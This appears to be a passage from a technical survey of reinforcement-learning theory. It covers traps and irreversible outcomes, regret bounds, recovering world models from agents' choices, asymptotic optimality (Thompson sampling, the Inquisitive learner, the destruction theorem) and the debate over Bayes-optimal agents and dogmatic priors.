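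Some results about Bayesian agents hold in every set of environments, with or without traps, but they are much weaker. For example, Hutter proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the set and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that in the set of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a first situation in which they act differently. As in the Heaven and Hell example, some computable environment leads to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

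*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives another such result, that a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy in any environment its prior includes. The agent that keeps pressing the safe button correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 per step, and an agent whose machine has stopped correctly predicts no reward. Neither learns what it would have received for acting differently, so the result does not imply that a Bayesian agent acts well.

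AIXI chooses its actions by an exhaustive search through possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions and takes the one that looks best if it then continues to behave as predicted. They prove that Self-AIXI inherits the self-optimising property under an extra condition. The behaviour it predicts for itself must become worth almost as much, according to its own beliefs, as that of the self-optimising policies. Catt and colleagues have not yet found an interesting case that meets all the conditions. They mention ergodic MDPs as a class with self-optimising policies, but they define value with geometric discounting, for which Hutter's proof fails. They concede that no widely recognised class may qualify under such discounting.

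### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy alone, even if the agent never built an explicit model.

Their environment is an MDP without rewards. They assume that it is finite and communicating, that its transition probabilities never change, and that it has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a list of such sequences, any one of which will do. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less,

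its probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible probability of success

Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. By putting different goals to the agent and seeing what it does first, one can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. The bound shrinks with depth even if δ is close to 1. By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

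To find the probability *p* that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the method offers the agent a choice between two versions of a task, much like a bet. In both, the agent has to go to *s*, take *a*, observe the outcome, and return to *s*, repeating this until it has made *N* attempts. It succeeds in one version if the outcome is *s′* at most *k* times, and in the other if the outcome is *s′* more than *k* times. Each version begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

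Let *N* = 20 and *p* = 0.3. The chance of at most 5 such outcomes is 0.42, and the chance of at most 6 is 0.61. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 5 and on "at most *k*" from *k* = 6. The switch at 6 gives the estimate 6/20 = 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 can bet on the less likely side when the odds are close, so it may switch anywhere from 5 to 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

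These chances come from the binomial distribution, which applies only if the agent can be sure of completing all 20 attempts. To prove that it can, Richens and colleagues first imagine an extra action that takes the agent straight back to *s* from anywhere. With this action, the binomial chances are the best possible. They then show that the agent can do equally well without it. In a communicating environment, some policy returns to *s* with probability 1, and a slow return does no harm because the goals have no deadline.

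They also tested the method on a randomly generated communicating environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from trajectories of random actions and failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n. This suggests that the competence condition is stricter than necessary. The experiment gives no evidence about whether the reachability condition is needed, because the environment satisfied it.

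### When an outcome is permanent

Suppose a running machine has a button *e* that stops it for good with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it running. It also has two harmless buttons that the agent can use to signal its bet. The machine can stop only once, so "more than *k* stops in *N* presses" is impossible for every *k* of 1 or more. Any behavior then meets the competence condition for that task, because (1 − δ) times zero is zero. When the impossible task is one side of a bet, any agent with δ below 1 takes the other side, whatever *p* is.

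The agent has a real choice only in the bet with *k* = 0. The chance of no stops is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one stop is p(1 − p)^(N−1) rather than 1 − (1 − p)^N, because the agent must still complete all *N* presses, so the stop has to come on the last one. A perfect agent therefore chooses "no stops" if *p* is below 1/2 and "at least one" if *p* is above it, whatever the value of *N*. The method then gives an estimate of either 0 or 1/N. With 100 presses and *p* = 0.9, it estimates the danger at 0.01, although the error formula would allow an error of only 0.03.

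Choosing better goals would not reveal *p* if button *e* is the only source of chance in the environment and *p* is above 1/2. Suppose two plans for a goal differ in which stops let them succeed, and consider the first press at which a stop would let only one of them succeed. That plan is better, because a stop at that press is more likely than all later outcomes combined. The same policy can therefore be optimal for every goal and every *p* between 1/2 and 1. Examining this policy could not show whether the button stops the machine 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so the theorem is false without its reachability assumption.

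Much of the model can be recovered, however. The counting method still works for any action in a state that the agent can be sure of reaching, and of returning to after every outcome. These repeatable actions can then be used to measure the probabilities of the others. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin next to the machine as often as it likes. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results. One can let the agent either press *e* once, succeeding if the machine stops, or toss the coin ten times, succeeding if it gets one of *m* listed results. A perfect agent presses the button if *p* is greater than *m*/1,024. Varying *m* locates *p* to within 0.001.

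If the agent has δ = 0.1, these choices determine *p* only to within about 10 per cent of its value. Goals that require the machine to survive several presses allow a more accurate estimate. The chance of surviving ten presses is (1 − *p*)^10, so a 10 per cent uncertainty in that chance corresponds to only about 1 per cent in 1 − *p*. Deeper goals therefore still give a more accurate model when there is a yardstick and an outcome that lets the agent try again.

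It is harder to infer the probabilities of an action's outcomes from the agent's policy when the agent can take that action only once. Suppose the agent starts in a hallway whose door leads to each of two connected rooms with probability 0.50, and there is no way back into the hallway. The agent is perfect except that it believes the probability for the first room is 0.52. Since it goes through the door at most once, this mistake changes its estimate of any plan's chance of success by at most 4 per cent in either direction. On every goal, of any depth, it therefore achieves at least 0.48/0.52, or 92 per cent, of the best possible chance of success, which satisfies the condition for δ = 0.1. But the same policy would be perfect in a world where the probability was 0.52, so it cannot show which of the two worlds the agent is in. In a communicating environment, by contrast, the error bound for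 a probability of 0.5 falls below 0.01 at a depth of about 5,600.

The hallway environment is weakly communicating, so the world-model theorem requires more than the absence of traps. Its proof requires that the agent can repeat every action it is asked about.

This limits one use that Richens and colleagues propose, which is to extract a world model from a capable agent and check whether its plans are safe. The probabilities of irreversible outcomes matter most for that check, but the theorem does not guarantee accurate estimates of them. Richens and colleagues also suggest that the risk of death may explain why animals need world models, since an animal may not get repeated attempts. That may well be true, but their theorem does not establish it, because an environment in which the agent can die is not communicating.

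A LessWrong post, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about …*, presents a related theorem without naming any reachability condition. In an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, a policy that is optimal for a non-constant reward carries S × log₂ A bits of information about the transition probabilities. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. The calculation assumes a uniform prior over all tables of transition probabilities. Under that prior, every entry in the table is almost surely greater than zero, so the environment is almost surely ergodic in the strict sense. The prior is therefore an implicit trap-free assumption. It is a strong one because it gives probability zero to environments with exact zeros in their tables, such as a machine that never restarts.

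### Later versions

Cifuentes extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see the state. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between the two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices provide no information. The error bound is also slightly larger. With 1,000 attempts, *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.022, compared with 0.017 for deterministic agents.

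An agent that cannot see the state cannot plan a route back to *s*, so Cifuentes lets it act at random after its first move. Since such an agent keeps returning to every hidden state, it achieves the same binomial chances. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail under a time penalty and does fail for goals about observations instead of hidden states. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

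Cifuentes's extension keeps the communicating assumption and relies on it more heavily than the original proof by Richens and colleagues does. The original proof only needs a way back to exist, because its agent can see where it is and take that route. Cifuentes's agent acts randomly, so it must be able to wander indefinitely without harm. If a reachable state had an action that permanently stopped everything, the agent would eventually take it.

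Another result of Cifuentes uses simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between getting outcome *s′* several times in a row and avoiding it several times in a row. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound, and the number of goals the agent must be given grows only in proportion to *n*. Permanent outcomes cause the same problem here, because they cannot happen twice in a row.

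*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) comes closest to dropping the assumption that the agent can return to earlier states. Goyal and Yadav prove that if the environment resets between episodes, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations evolve. The resets recreate earlier histories, so one can probe the agent repeatedly from the same point. They need not be exact. Accepting a belief state close to the intended one adds only a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the amount of data required. For example, if each episode starts with a working machine, one can count how often it stops, even though no action within an episode restarts it. Someone or something must still reset the machine between episodes, which is realistic for a simulator but not for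 an agent that has only one run.

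## Judging an agent from wherever it ends up

The regret guarantees in the previous sections compare an agent with a rival that made no mistakes. One can instead leave the traps in the environment and relax the comparison, asking only that the agent eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. For a policy π and the history *h* so far, the quantity that matters is the gap

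V\*(h) − V^π(h)

Both values are discounted and divided by the total weight of the remaining rewards, as in the definition of recoverability. Without this division, the gap would tend to zero simply because discounting shrinks distant rewards. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a set of environments if the gap tends to zero in every one of them. If the agent stops the machine for good at step 1, both values, and therefore the gap, are 0 from step 2 onwards.

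Agents can meet this standard in very general environments, which is its great advantage. Worlds A and B rule out sublinear regret, but an agent can meet this standard in both, because its gap is zero if it sticks to the right button or has already pressed the wrong one. Some agents meet the standard in every computable environment, including those in which no situation recurs, such as a chatbot's conversation with a person.

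### Resets and forgiving definitions

Many results about regret forgive past errors in a simpler way, by dividing the agent's life into episodes of *H* steps. After each episode, the environment returns to a starting state. The regret over *K* episodes is

sum over k = 1, …, K of [V\*(s_k) − V^(π_k)(s_k)]

where s_k is the starting state of episode *k*, π_k is the policy the agent uses in it, and the values are expected total rewards within the episode. If worlds A and B restart every 100 steps, the agent's total regret need not exceed 100, for the same reason as with the machine that restarts by itself.

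*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the best possible worst-case regret in episodic MDPs as order √(HSAT), ignoring logarithms, where *T* is the total number of steps. This resembles the lower bound √(DSAT) of Jaksch and colleagues, with the episode length *H* in place of the diameter *D*. The agent doesn't need to be able to return to earlier states, because a mistake can lower its reward only for the rest of the episode.

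This only works if the reset happens regardless of what the agent does. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers tasks in which an episode ends only when the agent reaches a goal. Some policies may never reach it, and if the agent had to follow one of them until the episode ended, its regret would be infinite. The paper therefore lets the agent change policy during an episode and counts the costs it actually incurs, which helps as long as the agent can still reach the goal.

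Even without resets, regret can also be defined so that an irreversible error stops adding to it. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) adds up V\*(s_t) − V^(π_t)(s_t) over the states s_t that the agent visits. With γ = 0.999 and unscaled values, an agent that stops the machine at step 1 incurs a regret of 1,000 at that step and none afterwards, whereas its ordinary regret after a million steps is a million.

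### Strong, weak and in mean

The agent's history is random, so the gap can tend to zero in several senses. An agent is

- *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero with probability 1;
- *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first *t* steps tends to zero with probability 1;
- asymptotically optimal *in mean* if the expected gap at step *t* tends to zero.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent plays the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so the agent is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. It is weakly optimal, because its errors become so rare that the average gap tends to 0.

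Suppose the agent plays the bad machine throughout steps 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/n, independently for each *n*, and the good one otherwise. The expected gap tends to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so the agent has infinitely many bad stretches. By the end of each one, it has spent at least half its steps on the bad machine, so it is not weakly optimal.

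### The need to keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced strong and weak asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* and studied both in the set of all deterministic computable environments. They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in that set if the discount function is computable.

In the proof, the action *up* gives a reward of 0.5 and *down* gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of *down*, where a long run covers a quarter of its discount weight (288 steps when γ = 0.999). A second environment is identical up to that point, but a long run of *down* afterwards unlocks a reward of 1 per step forever. Starting such a run is worth about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for *up*. Because the agent has stopped trying long runs, it never learns which environment it is in, and in the second its value stays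 about 0.25 below the optimum, even though neither environment has a trap.

Weak optimality allows an agent to keep exploring, but no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, some computable environment calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Weak optimality is also impossible for deterministic policies if the agent's horizon grows too fast. With weights 1/(k(k + 1)), as with 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to *t*, so a search long enough to matter takes about as many steps as the agent has already taken. The agent would have to make infinitely many such searches, and the reward lost to them would never vanish from the average.

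Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, where the horizon is fixed, but the agent is not computable. It keeps a list of all the environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step *k* it also starts a burst of about log *k* random actions with probability 1/k. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, but they keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. If the agent's model kept causing serious errors, infinitely many bursts would begin when it was wrong, and in one of them the random actions would happen to match the truly optimal policy for long enough to refute the model.

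*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the impossibility results cover only deterministic policies. A randomising agent can explore with probability 1/*t* at step *t*. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent never stops exploring. Its gap still tends to zero, because a policy's value averages over the agent's own random choices.

### Thompson sampling

Bayes-optimal agents do not meet the standard in general environments, because they may decide that their current behaviour is good enough and stop exploring. Leike and colleagues show that a different use of the same beliefs does meet it. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent

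1. draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs;
2. follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon;
3. updates its beliefs on everything it has seen, and draws again.

"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable set of environments, provided its prior gives each member a positive probability. The environments may be random and partly observed, and may contain many traps.

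We can see why it works by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups. In the first group, the optimal policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one of these environments does no harm. The second group predicts more reward than the agent can get in the true environment, so when the agent acts on a draw from this group, it gets less than predicted and learns something. The third group predicts too little reward. Acting on a draw from this group may teach the agent nothing, but after a draw from the first group, the agent gets more reward than the third group predicts. Draws from the first group keep happening because it contains the true environment, which never loses all its probability. Over time, the second and third groups lose their probability.

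Luck in random environments complicates this argument, so the full proof uses predictions instead. An agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate with experience. Here, that policy has some chance of following the optimal policy of any environment ρ that remains plausible, so the predictions become accurate for those policies too. The true environment μ and a typical draw ρ then give nearly the same value to each other's optimal policies:

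best value in μ ≈ value in ρ of μ's best policy ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value in μ of ρ's best policy

The policy that the agent follows is therefore nearly optimal in μ.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a policy for a whole horizon. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a two-step detour gives none. The detour may start leading to a larger reward at any time, and the agent can find out only by completing it, so it sets out infinitely often. An agent that knew the detour was fruitless would turn back after the first step, but this one carries on. With γ = 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below the optimal value each time.

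### The Inquisitive learner

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a randomising agent can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. Their Inquisitive learner, or Inq, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, but it sometimes explores to gain information. It measures the information in a stretch of history by how far its beliefs move:

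information gain = sum over ν of w′(ν) × log [w′(ν) / w(ν)]

Here w(ν) and w′(ν) are the probabilities of environment ν before and after. If the agent considers worlds A and B equally likely, pressing a button reveals which world it is in and provides 1 bit of information. One look at the lamp, which is right three times out of four, provides about 0.19 bits.

For each length *m*, Inq finds the *m*-step plan, or "expedition", with the highest expected information gain. At every step, it follows each current expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The maximum is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. Inq chooses again at each step, so it completes a long expedition only if it happens to choose it many times in a row. This is slow, but it avoids the commitment that prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

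The proof uses the fact that Inq's prior has finite entropy, which limits how much information Inq can gain. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level, Inq would complete it again and again and exceed this limit. The exploration probabilities therefore tend to zero, which can only happen if even the most informative expedition would yield almost no new information. Inq can then predict the results of any *m*-step plan, so the plan that looks best to it is nearly the best.

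The proof requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting, because otherwise the length of the agent's plans might grow faster than its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. For that class of environments, Inq is incomputable, as any strongly optimal agent must be. In experiments on grids without traps, a computable approximation of Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and better on a 20 × 20 grid.

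### Optimal inside a trap

Leike and colleagues themselves make the main objection to all these results. Once an agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal, so asymptotic optimality doesn't require the agent to avoid traps. Lattimore and Hutter had already made the same point about an agent that sends itself to an inescapable "hell". In worlds A and B with even odds, Thompson sampling stops the machine half the time, and both outcomes satisfy the theorem. In the same worlds, the one-step expedition Inq rates highest is pressing a button rather than looking at the lamp, because its measure of information ignores the harm that getting the answer might do.

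An agent might still stay safe if it could meet the standard without entering the traps. Leike and colleagues also doubt that it could, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is a high reward inside.

Suppose button *a* gives a reward of 0.9 per step and keeps the machine running, while button *b* stops it for good. An agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment must also do well in a second environment, identical except that *b* leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. If the agent never pressed *b* there, its value would stay about 0.1 below the optimum, so it must eventually press *b* with probability 1. The two environments look the same until the agent presses *b*, so it must also press *b* in the first one and stop the machine.

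### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues turn this argument into a general theorem in their later paper on curiosity. If an agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment and the true environment satisfies one assumption, the agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

They leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds for any event, and destruction is only the most interesting one.

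An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of *k* steps would cause the event with probability at least some fixed ε > 0. An agent is incapacitated if its destruction is not accessible infinitely often, which means it eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues defend the term "incapacitated" by noting that an ordinary person can always find a way to come to harm, and that removing every means of doing so, as when a mental hospital takes away pens, also removes a great deal else.

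The assumption about the true environment is called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value must not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Individual rewards of 1 are allowed, even infinitely often. If button *a* gave a reward of 1 at every step, the machine would violate the assumption, and an agent could safely ignore *b* because no treasure could be better.

The proof first shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent carries out some plan of *m* steps in such a situation only *n* times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has been carried out *n* + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. If the plan takes one step, the agent is one action away from these rewards infinitely often but never reaches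 them. Its value stays below 1 by No Heaven, so its gap in that environment does not tend to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. For longer plans, the same argument applies one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first *m* − 1 steps infinitely often, it must also take the last one infinitely often.

If destruction remains accessible, the agent carries out the destructive plan infinitely often, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε. The probability of surviving *n* separate attempts is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows. With ε = 1 per cent, this bound is about 0.00004 after a thousand attempts.

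One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### How much the theorem proves

"Incapacitated" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. The agent in the two rooms counts as incapacitated from the start because nothing there can destroy it. An agent that learns to fence off every cliff also counts as incapacitated. The theorem is worrying only where destruction would otherwise remain possible.

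It also sets no deadline. An agent that makes its attempts at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 in its first million steps. If ε = 1 per cent, it has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all.

The range of environments matters most, because the proof needs the agent to treat it as possible that any untried plan leads to a heaven. If *b* stops the machine in every environment of the set, an agent can be strongly optimal for that set without ever pressing *b*. In the comments on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader makes a similar objection: the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so nobody needs to explore so exhaustively. The post's author replies that we can only be pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That fairly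 describes the choice between the safe button and the untried one, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem, since an agent facing that choice may decline the risk.

Cohen and colleagues state a second version for weakly optimal agents, in which the dangerous situation must recur in a share of steps that stays above some positive level. The published proof shows that the agent cannot be one action away from heaven in such a share of steps, but wrongly concludes that this happens only finitely often. The argument still works for dangers that take a single action. It may fail for longer plans, because a short-sighted agent may have no reason to carry them out. With γ = 0.9, a heaven that lies behind ten unrewarded steps is worth only 0.35, so an agent that already earns 0.9 per step has no reason to go there.

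The paper also lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues left that question open. This makes little difference for single-action dangers, because a gap that recurs in a fixed share of steps also rules out optimality in mean. In the machine example, suppose the agent's prior gives treasure worlds a probability of one in a million. Nothing the agent sees before pressing *b* can make these worlds less likely, so it samples one about once in a million draws and then presses *b*.

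Cohen and colleagues also tested approximations of three such agents on 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step for ever. Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp (another agent that explores to gain information) all explored until they fell into traps. As a remedy, the paper proposes Mentee, an agent that leaves exploring to a mentor.

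### When the standard does limit regret

An agent that is optimal from wherever it stands can still have regret that grows in proportion to time, because it may be standing in the wrong place. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) splits expected discounted regret into the loss before a given step and the loss from that step on. The later loss can be split again:

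E^π\*[V\*(h)] − E^π[V^π(h)] = (E^π\*[V\*(h)] − E^π[V\*(h)]) + E^π[V\*(h) − V^π(h)]

The first term on the right is the loss from being in a worse position, and it goes to zero in a recoverable environment. The second is the loss from acting suboptimally from that position, and it goes to zero if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.

Leike and colleagues prove that the two properties together give sublinear regret if the discount function is well behaved. The weights must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than *t*. These conditions are needed because regret counts every reward equally, while the agent's values are discounted. Suppose that from step t₀ on, the agent's discounted shortfall in reward, per unit of remaining weight, stays below ε. Then its total shortfall after *m* steps is at most

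t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) × H_m(ε)

where H_m(ε) is the effective horizon at step *m*. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, t₀ = 10,000 and ε = 1 per cent, this comes to about 29,300 after a million steps, or 0.03 per step. As *m* grows, the first and last terms become negligible compared with *m*, and ε can be as small as one likes. The theorem gives no rate, however, because nothing limits how large t₀ must be for a given ε.

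Each condition rules out a case in which regret could grow linearly. If every second step had zero weight, the agent could waste all those steps without lowering its value, and its regret would then be linear. Weights that swing between high and low have a similar effect, because the agent may take its losses when the weight is low. If the horizon grew in proportion to *t*, the agent might keep spending a fixed fraction of its time exploring. The stopped machine is a counterexample if recoverability is dropped, and an agent that always plays the slot machine that pays 0 is one if asymptotic optimality is dropped.

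The converse is false. The agent that plays the bad slot machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, and its environment is recoverable. But its gap returns to at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it is not optimal in mean. Errors at predictable steps add little regret if they are rare enough, but optimality in mean requires the expected gap to be small at every late step.

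Strong optimality implies optimality in mean, so the theorem also applies to Inq. But Inq needs a bounded horizon, and with a fixed γ even the cup game with visible rewards is not recoverable. Thompson sampling does not need a bounded horizon, and if the horizon grows slowly enough, it has sublinear regret in every finite weakly communicating POMDP that its prior includes, as long as the agent can see its rewards.

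## Letting prior beliefs decide which risks to take

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep testing possibilities that it has good reason to fear. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to, because it maximises expected reward under its prior. If it thinks a button will probably stop the machine and it has little to gain from pressing it, it leaves the button alone. With discounting, a Bayes-optimal policy exists whether or not the environments contain traps, so Bayes-optimality still makes sense as a standard in worlds A and B, where no agent can guarantee low regret. However, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well in its actual environment.

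### When the gamble is worth taking

The safe button *c* again gives 0.5 per step, and the untried button *d* leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. The agent assigns probability *q* to the reward being 1. Pressing *d* at once gives an expected reward of *q* per step, and never pressing it gives 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore presses *d* if *q* is above 0.5 and never presses it if *q* is below 0.5. If *c* gave *w* per step instead, the threshold would be *w*.

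Suppose *q* = 0.4. Every press of *c* gives 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent's probability stays at 0.4. If the world is good, the agent never finds out. An agent with *q* = 0.6 presses *d* and finds out immediately, but in the bad world it can no longer use the knowledge.

The Bayesian regret of a policy is its regret averaged over the prior. An agent that knew the true world would press *d* only in the good one and would earn q + (1 − q)/2 per step on average. The Bayes-optimal agent earns *q* or 0.5, whichever is larger, so its Bayesian regret per step is

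min(q, 1 − q) / 2

This is 0.2 for both *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, and no policy can do better. Kosoy calls a prior learnable if the lowest achievable Bayesian regret, measured in scaled discounted reward, tends to zero as γ approaches 1. This prior is unlearnable unless *q* is 0 or 1. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy adds that traps are especially hard to avoid when an agent deals with other agents, because the others remember what it did.

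A source of safe evidence can make the prior learnable. Suppose a lamp shows green three times out of four in the good world and red three times out of four in the bad one. With *q* = 0.4, one green light raises the agent's probability of the good world to 0.67, and one red light lowers it to 0.18. If the agent looks once and presses *d* only after a green light, its expected reward is 0.575 per step instead of 0.5. A patient agent looks many times, and its Bayesian regret tends to zero. It investigates first without being told to, because investigating raises its expected reward.

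Treating the outcome of *d* as a coin toss inside the machine removes the regret but leaves the Bayes-optimal policy unchanged, because the policy depends only on the overall probabilities. Kosoy suggests using this choice of description to identify what an agent can still learn under an unlearnable prior. Suppose *q* = 0.4 and the agent also does not know which of two harmless buttons gives the 0.5. Compared with an agent that knows everything, it loses 0.2 per step for ever. Compared with one that knows only which harmless button to press, it loses almost nothing, because it can learn this by trying one of them.

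### Taylor and Kosoy on the right standard

In online comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argued about whether Bayes-optimality is enough. Kosoy wanted to define intelligence by diminishing regret, which requires some assumption that excludes pairs like worlds A and B. Taylor would exclude neither world, and proposed giving up the asymptotic guarantee and maximising expected utility under a fixed prior. She thought such guarantees suit bounded problems and do not apply to steering a civilisation.

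Her example was an agent that gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would destroy other dangerous technology. Under posterior sampling, the agent acts on this hypothesis in 5 per cent of its learning episodes. If its beliefs do not change, it has a 64 per cent chance of starting a war within 20 episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the possible benefit against the 95 per cent probability of disaster and does not start a war.

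Kosoy replied that she was looking for a condition under which an agent learns enough about a trap before reaching it. She imagined a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, then humanity, then an individual person. The first falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, where ε₀T₀ is far below 1. The second then takes over with everything the first has observed, which keeps its own rate below some small ε₁, and so on. With ε₀ at one in a million and T₀ at 10,000, the first stage carries a risk of at most 1 per cent. The risks must also shrink from stage to stage, since a hundred stages at 1 per cent each would give a 63 per cent chance of falling into a trap.

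Taylor objected that most species have gone extinct, and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, which trial and error cannot replace. Kosoy answered that her condition does not require such experiments, because people have already learned from earlier stages that nuclear war is a bad idea. But she conceded that the condition might only amount to assuming that the prior is learnable. Taylor found the approach interesting but expected the real world to violate the condition, and would not consider an algorithm safe if it relied on that condition.

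Kosoy's main objection to Bayes-optimality is that it concerns an average over many possible universes, while people observe only one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that without a guarantee for individual environments, it is unclear why a Bayes-optimal agent should do especially well in this one. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets, which suggests to her that some such guarantee exists. Taylor's explanation was that evolution tries many priors and keeps the ones that work. That explains the ability to gather berries better than the ability to design rockets, and it does not explain why any simple prior works well in this universe.

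The two standards partly serve different purposes. Bayes-optimality gives an agent that has to act now a way to choose, even when no guarantee is possible. A designer who wants to know whether the agent will succeed needs more than Bayes-optimality, unless the designer already trusts the prior. Taylor thought that specifying the right prior directly would be hard.

### A fear that experience cannot correct

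If the prior is bad, the agent may never correct it. Kosoy describes a mild case, which she calls Bayesian paranoia. An agent that thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns that doing so is harmless.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that this can happen with any behaviour, even if the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. Take any such prior, and let ξ be the average of all the environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. Then choose any computable policy π and any number ε above 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter construct a new prior under which π always prescribes the only optimal action, provided that

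- the agent has followed π so far, and
- continuing to follow π has a value above ε according to ξ.

The new prior, which they call dogmatic, gives a large weight to an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights add up to less than 1, which their framework allows, and only the ratio between them matters here. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives ν a probability of about 91 per cent and ξ about 9 per cent. Departing from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most about 0.09 overall. Following π is worth more than 0.1, so the agent follows it. As long as it does, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their probabilities never change.

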